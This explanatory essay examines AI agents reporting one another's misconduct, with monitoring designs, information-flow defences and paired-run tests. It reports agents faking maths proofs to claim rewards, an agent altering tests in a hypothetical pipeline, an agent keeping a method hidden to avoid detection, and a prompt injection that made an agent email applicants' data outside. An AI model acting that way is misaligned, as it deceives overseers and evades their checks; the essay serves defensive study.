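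In a Google DeepMind experiment described by Cadena 3 and Diario Popular, researchers gave 100 agents with varied personalities 71 hard mathematical problems and told them to follow the rules or risk losing their reward. One agent found a way to submit a solution without solving the problem. The trick spread, and the agents claimed to have solved 34 problems in 27 minutes, including the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open question. But about a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating. They audited the false proofs, warned others and organised a boycott, and eventually outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14. When their complaints got no attention, they used a tool for reporting software faults to reach people.

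The instructions probably explain part of the difference. The DeepMind agents had explicit rules, a stated penalty and a tool for reaching a person, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly shared an interest in cheating and saw no way to reach one. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

Davide Paglieri, who led the DeepMind study, told Diario Popular that after one agent spoke out, others joined as fast as the cheating had spread. This may help expose misconduct, but it also means that the 24 objectors were not independent witnesses. A false accusation might have spread in the same way, though in this case the agents could check the proofs themselves.

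### Should agents report one another?

The best argument for flags is that they can give early warning. In the Hugging Face case, 53 agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of its first message, roughly two days before the attack on Hugging Face became serious. If each had had a 1% chance of alerting a person, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one alert in those three hours would have been 41%. With all 1,200 agents, an alert would have been almost certain. But many of the agents were copies of one model, so if one copy didn't think of reporting, the others might not have either. Clear instructions to report would therefore help more than adding agents who could report.

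False accusations are the most obvious risk. *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi*, an article on the Italian technology site Multiplayer.it, points out that an agent can be mistaken and that someone could manipulate its reports, and concludes that people should verify a report before relying on it. This works as long as a report leads only to a review, since the accused agent loses nothing if the reviewer finds no misconduct, but it fails if receivers treat the accusation itself as a finding.

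Agents could also send reports under another agent's name. On the Hugging Face agents' board, anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another and setting off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign important messages, and at least 19 posted public keys, but at least one agent accepted a signed message without checking the signature. A company that takes reports from agents should have its software attach the sender's identity instead of relying on the agents to identify themselves.

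*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses abuse in more detail. It proposes an institution that monitors for broken rules, provides authorised channels for reports, screens and verifies those reports, and protects against retaliation and false reports. A report goes first to the organisation's own compliance staff, but may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent. A pseudonym replaces the reporter's name, and only designated investigators can look up the reporter's identity.

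To count as protected whistleblowing in this scheme, a claim must be coherent and must not conflict with highly reliable evidence. A false claim can easily pass that test if there is no good evidence either way. The test is acceptable for opening an investigation, but the company would need a much stricter one before it restricted or sanctioned anyone.

Slavkovik and colleagues apply the scheme to reports about the organisation that makes or runs an agent. They call reports about other agents perhaps the hardest case to argue for, because it isn't clear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour. This objection is weak for B, which has A's whole transcript, but much stronger for an agent that has seen only a peer's message and guesses the rest. Such an agent should say in its report what it saw.

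The concern about surveillance is harder to answer. Agents handle people's private business, so an agent that reports on another may also disclose what a customer wrote. Slavkovik and colleagues treat disclosures about users as a separate question of when to break confidentiality, and they favour very strong privacy in the home. They also warn that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract privileged information. The refund company can avoid most of these risks by keeping reports in-house and having B cite message numbers instead of copying customers' details. The company has less control over reports sent to an external hotline, particularly if the agent can make them public.

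Being watched may also lead agents to hide misconduct. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent considered keeping a method off the message board until it had read the data it wanted, to avoid a "swarm and service patch". Wijk and colleagues think it may have worried that other agents would use the method and alert people. Agents that expect their peers to report them have a reason to share less, and investigators could lose records like that board. This is a reason to keep collecting transcripts and logs that don't depend on what agents choose to share, but it hardly justifies telling agents not to report each other.

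Finally, flags take up reviewers' time. At 48 minutes for a full transcript, the refund company's 88 reviews take about 70 hours a month. If ten agents, each with B's error rates and with unrelated errors, could all report on every task, about 40% of innocent tasks would draw at least one false report. Reviewing every task with a report would then take 431 reviews, or 345 hours. Requiring two reports before a review would cut this to 132 reviews and still catch almost every tampered test. That is much better than B does alone, but the gain would shrink quickly if the agents' errors were related. A single report of something far more harmful than a wrong refund should still go to a person at once, because a review should require less evidence when missing a case would do more harm.

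## Whether a claim can be kept to its purpose

The refund company allows B's reports to be used only to open reviews, but it can't easily tell whether D obeys. If D reads "A altered a test" and then gives the next refund task to another agent, D may be acting on the report or may have chosen that agent because it was free, and the record of the assignment would be the same either way.

### The condition

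B's report stays within its purpose if changing it can change whether someone reviews the case, but nothing else that D does. Let c be the report, x everything else D has received, and O all of D's decisions apart from the decision to open a review. A model may decide differently each time, so the condition compares probabilities:

P(O | x, c) = P(O | x, c′) for every x and every pair of reports c and c′.

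One possible value of c is no report at all. The condition also covers favorable reports. If B clears A and D therefore skips its other checks on A's code, D has used the report for a purpose the company didn't allow.

Computer security has a similar condition called noninterference, which a system satisfies if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adapts this to AI agents by ranking labels and requiring that a result depend only on inputs with the same label or a lower one. In the refund pipeline, B's report corresponds to the secret input, and D's ordinary decisions correspond to the public outputs. The request for a review is the only output that may depend on the report.

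The review requires an exception. If a reviewer opens message 212 and finds the edit, D should send A's code back, which it wouldn't have done without B's report. The company can allow this as long as D acts on the reviewer's finding and that finding rests only on the transcript. If the reviewer agreed with B because B sounded sure, B's unverified report would look verified.

An open review can also reveal the report. If D sees that A's case is under review, and only B's charges open reviews, D can infer what B wrote. The company could hide the review queue from D or add random tasks to it. If it reviewed 88 unreported tasks a month alongside the 88 reported ones, the chance that a task under review contained tampering would fall from 45.7% to about 23%. The extra reviews would take another 70 hours of reading, but they would also show what B misses.

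### Telling the receiver what a claim is for

The easiest approach is to add a sentence to D's prompt telling it to use the claim only for its intended purpose, much as a judge instructs a jury under Rule 105. Such instructions have often failed with people. Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, told mock jurors about a defendant's criminal record and instructed them to use it only to judge whether he was a believable witness. The record made them more likely to convict him but didn't change how believable they found him.

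The reason for the restriction seems to matter. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Sommers had mock jurors read about a murder trial with an incriminating wiretap. When the judge excluded the wiretap as illegally obtained, it still made jurors more likely to convict. When the judge excluded it as unreliable, they voted much like jurors who had never heard of it. The company restricts B's reports because more than half of them are wrong, so it should give D that reason along with the rule.

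Irrelevant information in a prompt can also affect a language model's judgments. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

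Kapetanovic and colleagues then told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision notes. On the one summarisation task they tried, the note lowered the score by 0.43 points without this warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting the result. A test that compared only low and high earlier scores would therefore have suggested that the warning worked, even though the presence of the note still lowered the result.

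The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages by whether they broke the rules. On 219 messages, a wrong label from an earlier stage cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label, give or take five points. The warning helped less on another 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabeled. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them when it didn't see the wrong label and 22.5% when it did. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant notes out of the prompt where possible.

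Other experiments also had mixed results. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) told four models to treat part of a tool's description as cosmetic, but the description still influenced two of them. Claude Opus stopped using the tool, which suggests that an instruction to ignore something can have unintended effects on behaviour. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which false assurances made models worse at auditing code, and prompts did not reliably correct this. It also cites a study in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect of a misleading signal depends on the task and the signal's form.

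D's instruction is probably harder to follow than any of these. The models only had to ignore something, but D has to use B's report when it decides about a review and then ignore it when it assigns work a moment later.

### How agents in senior roles treat what they receive

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in roles much like D's. The roles were a conference chair who decided on papers after reading reviews, a judge who ruled on a case after reading lawyers' arguments, and a parliamentary committee chair who reported what witnesses had said. The models could open the full paper, the court record or the evidence. Xie and colleagues wrote the subordinates' material in advance so they could change one part of a case and keep the rest the same.

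The judges rarely repeated a false fact that they could check. When one side's lawyer misstated a fact such as the lower court's decision, the judges repeated the error as true in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. These were real US Supreme Court cases, though, so the models may have remembered the cases instead of checking the record.

The conference chairs were easier to sway. In one design, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review argued for it. The models followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. They disagreed with the conference 31% of the time even when they saw no reviews, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points.

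A prompt that told the chair to decide independently of vote counts lowered the 48% to 28%. It also lowered the models' agreement with a majority whose reviews were detailed and on the conference's side, from 99% to 91%. A prompt that tells D to be wary of B could likewise make D dismiss B's better reports. Adding another senior agent is unlikely to help much. Each paper went through two chairs, and without the extra prompt the second accepted the first's recommendation in 933 of 944 decisions.

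The committee chairs often dropped the limits that witnesses had placed on their evidence, such as a small sample. Of the claims the models cited, 47% had lost both of their stated limits, and this fell to 33% when the prompt listed the chair's duties. The absolute figures are uncertain, because three human annotators put the loss anywhere from 14% to 85%. "For review only" is the same kind of limit, so if D mentions B's charge in a message to another agent, the charge could easily arrive without those words.

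### Labels that follow the data

A restriction is safer when it is enforced in software that no model can reword. The simplest design sends B's reports directly to a separate reviewer and never to D or any other agent that assigns work. Those agents could then act on a report only if it leaked from the review queue.

In some pipelines D has to handle the report because D is the agent that opens reviews. Information-flow control lets an agent pass something on without reading it. Researchers have applied it to AI agents mainly as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. One such defence is FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. With different labels, the refund company could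 use it like this:

1. The software labels every piece of data "general" or "review only". B's reports get the second label.
2. Anything made from several pieces of data takes the strictest label among them. If C combines B's report with A's final message, C's line is "review only".
3. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. The tool that opens a review accepts both labels, but the tools that assign work, accept code or send messages accept only "general".
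4. If D reads C's line, the label spreads to everything D writes afterwards, because nobody can tell which part of a conversation influenced a model. The software then stops D from assigning any work.
5. To avoid this, the software stores C's line out of D's sight and gives D only a name for it, such as "report_17". D can hand that name to the review tool, which receives the contents.

The names must not give the report away either, so the software should create one for every task, including the ones B clears.

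FIDES has an exception that would defeat the company's purpose. An agent may ask a second model, which has no tools, a yes-or-no question about hidden text, and a rule can let the agent act on the answer. This is reasonable when the concern is prompt injection, because a yes or no leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction. But the agent could also ask "Did B accuse A?", and D mustn't use the answer to that question.

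CaMeL, a related defence, has one model write a complete program from the user's request before any outside data arrives, while a second model without tools processes the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that outside data can't add steps to this program but can still decide which of the planned steps run. A program that opens a review if B reports A is fine for the company, but one that instead gives A's next task to someone else would also satisfy CaMeL's central guarantee, so the company would still need rules about which tools accept which labels.

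Neither system achieves full noninterference. FIDES blocks the direct use of labelled data, but someone who sees the order of an agent's tool calls could still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues consider blocking this too restrictive for general-purpose agents. The company can be stricter because it only has to keep one kind of report out of a few decisions.

Labels can also disappear when one agent writes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the hidden instruction as data. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary into its message to a notification agent, which took the whole message as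 instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to that address.

B's report could lose its label the same way if C pastes it into an ordinary message to D. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and stored values, which keep their labels.

These protections make agents less useful. With GPT-4o, FIDES stopped every attack in a standard benchmark but completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an unprotected agent. The loss is smaller with newer models. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two by less than one additional point. On a separate set of tasks with hidden attacks,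 the attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

In most of the failed tasks, the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. D could still read everything except B's reports, so the refund company would probably lose much less.

Telling the agent about the rules also helps. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extended FIDES to show the agent which labels its data carries and which tools accept them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the extended version finished 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

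### What each restriction loses

If D never learns of B's report, it keeps giving A refund tasks while the case waits for a reviewer, and it may accept the code with the tampered test. If B is right, this causes harm that D could have prevented. The company could have the review software place a temporary hold on A's code under a fixed rule. That would be a second permitted use of the report, so the company should say so openly and set a separate evidence threshold for the hold.

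The company could also reduce the report to a case number and a category, such as "case 17, test integrity". Other agents would then have nothing to quote or exaggerate, but the reviewer would have no evidence. The reviewer might have to read all 300 messages to find the edit, which takes 48 minutes.

A pointer such as "case 17, test integrity, message 212" would help. Reading the 20 messages around the edit takes about three minutes, so 88 reviews would take roughly five hours a month instead of 70. The pointer omits B's verdict, which could sway the reviewer as the earlier scores swayed Kapetanovic and colleagues' models. It also omits B's useful remark that it had not seen the refund policy. The reviewer could record a finding first and then read B's full report.

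A reviewer given a pointer may stop at message 212 and miss a message elsewhere that allowed the edit. The company can test for this with 200 transcripts, half of which it knows to contain tampering and half of which it knows to be innocent. The innocent half should include edits that a much earlier message permitted. For each transcript, different reviewers would get the bare flag, the pointer or B's full report, and the company would compare their findings and the time they took. A detection rate of 90% on the 100 tampered transcripts would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The pointer is good enough if reviewers who use it catch about as much tampering, and clear about as many innocent agents, as those who read everything.

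If the reviewer is a model, it will probably follow the pointer, since Xie and colleagues found that the median run opened every file available. But the conference chairs in their study opened the papers and still followed vague majorities, so the test should grade the findings and not just check whether the reviewer opened the right message.

Reports also need an expiry date. B wrongly reports 5% of innocent tasks. If its errors are independent, an agent that completes 100 tasks without tampering has a 99.4% chance of at least one false report. Without expiry, almost every busy agent would have a report against it, and the number of reports would mostly reflect how much work the agent had done.

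Expiry also removes correct reports. If reviewers get through only 50 of the 88 reports in a month and the other 38 expire, about 17 of those will be correct. The software should mark expired cases "not reviewed" and never "cleared". It can keep a copy that D can't read, because the company still needs the total to estimate how common tampering is.

### Testing D with paired runs

The company can find out whether D uses B's reports for other purposes by changing only the report and watching what D does. As in the reruns of A, it would restore a saved state, this time from just before D makes its decisions, and run D three times: with no report, with a report that A altered a test, and with a report that A altered nothing. The two reports should be similar in length and tone.

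The saved cases have to leave D a real choice. If A is the only agent that can repair refund code, D will give A the next task whatever B says, and the test will show nothing. In another of their designs, Xie and colleagues kept each paper's real split of votes and changed only which side had the detailed reviews. The decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs, possibly because the merits of most papers had already determined it.

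Suppose the company uses 200 saved cases in which A and another coding agent, E, are equally suited to the next refund task. The results might look like this:

| Report that D receives | D opens a review | D gives A the next task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 104 |
| A altered a test | 188 | 70 |
| A altered nothing | 6 | 108 |

The middle column confirms that D read the reports and used them as intended. The last column shows that D also used them for something else, since an unverified accusation led to A losing 34 of its 104 tasks.

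Because the runs are paired, the company can look at the individual changes. Say D moved the task from A to E in 46 cases when the charge was present, and from E to A in 12. The 12 are probably due to chance, because D doesn't always choose the same way twice. A's net loss is 34 of 200 cases, or 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points, so D is clearly giving A less work because of the charge.

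A received four more tasks with the favourable report. If D changed its choice in 24 cases, 14 towards A and ten away from it, the effect is two percentage points, with a margin of error of five. This is consistent with no effect, but also with a gain of up to seven points, so it doesn't show that D ignores favourable reports. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 1,150 cases.

The company should choose its main outcome before the test. D also decides whether to accept the code, how closely to check A's next job and what to tell other agents. If the company compared 20 such outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect one false alarm on average, even if D followed the rule perfectly.

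These runs stop before any review is finished. A second set should start after the review, with the reviewer's finding fixed as "A did nothing wrong" in all three versions. If A still gets less work when there was a charge, the report is influencing D even after a person has rejected it.

If D fails either test, the company can hide the reports and run the same cases again. It should do this once with the review queue visible to D and once with it hidden, to measure how much D infers from the queue.

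### When people receive the flags

A person can misuse B's report as easily as D can. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that anchoring, the influence of a number seen earlier, affects courtroom sentencing and financial markets, and persists even when people know about it and have good reason to be accurate.

People also defer to automated warnings. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid missed events that it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments that were always accurate contradicted it. The company's reviewers could similarly overlook tampering that B didn't report, or confirm B's accusation when the transcript shows that the task allowed the edit.

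Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who face constant requests for approval start granting them without looking. They reduce the number of requests by having a person approve a source once instead of approving each action based on it, so an email listing ten jobs needs one decision instead of ten. The refund company can't combine its reviews like this, since each report concerns a different transcript. Because more than half of B's reports are wrong, the company's reviewers may learn to close cases after a glance.

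A person who has already seen a case can't judge it afresh with a different report, so the company would need to adapt the paired test. It could randomly split its engineers into two groups, show both groups the same case but give only one a report, and compare how each group assigns the next tasks.

The company could test reviewers by occasionally slipping cases with known answers into their queue. Some would contain a false charge that the full transcript clearly refutes, and others would contain real tampering far from the message B cites. If reviewers often confirm the false charges, they are deferring to B. If they dismiss the real tampering, they are either reading only the part B points to or no longer reading carefully. The time they spend on each case should help show which.
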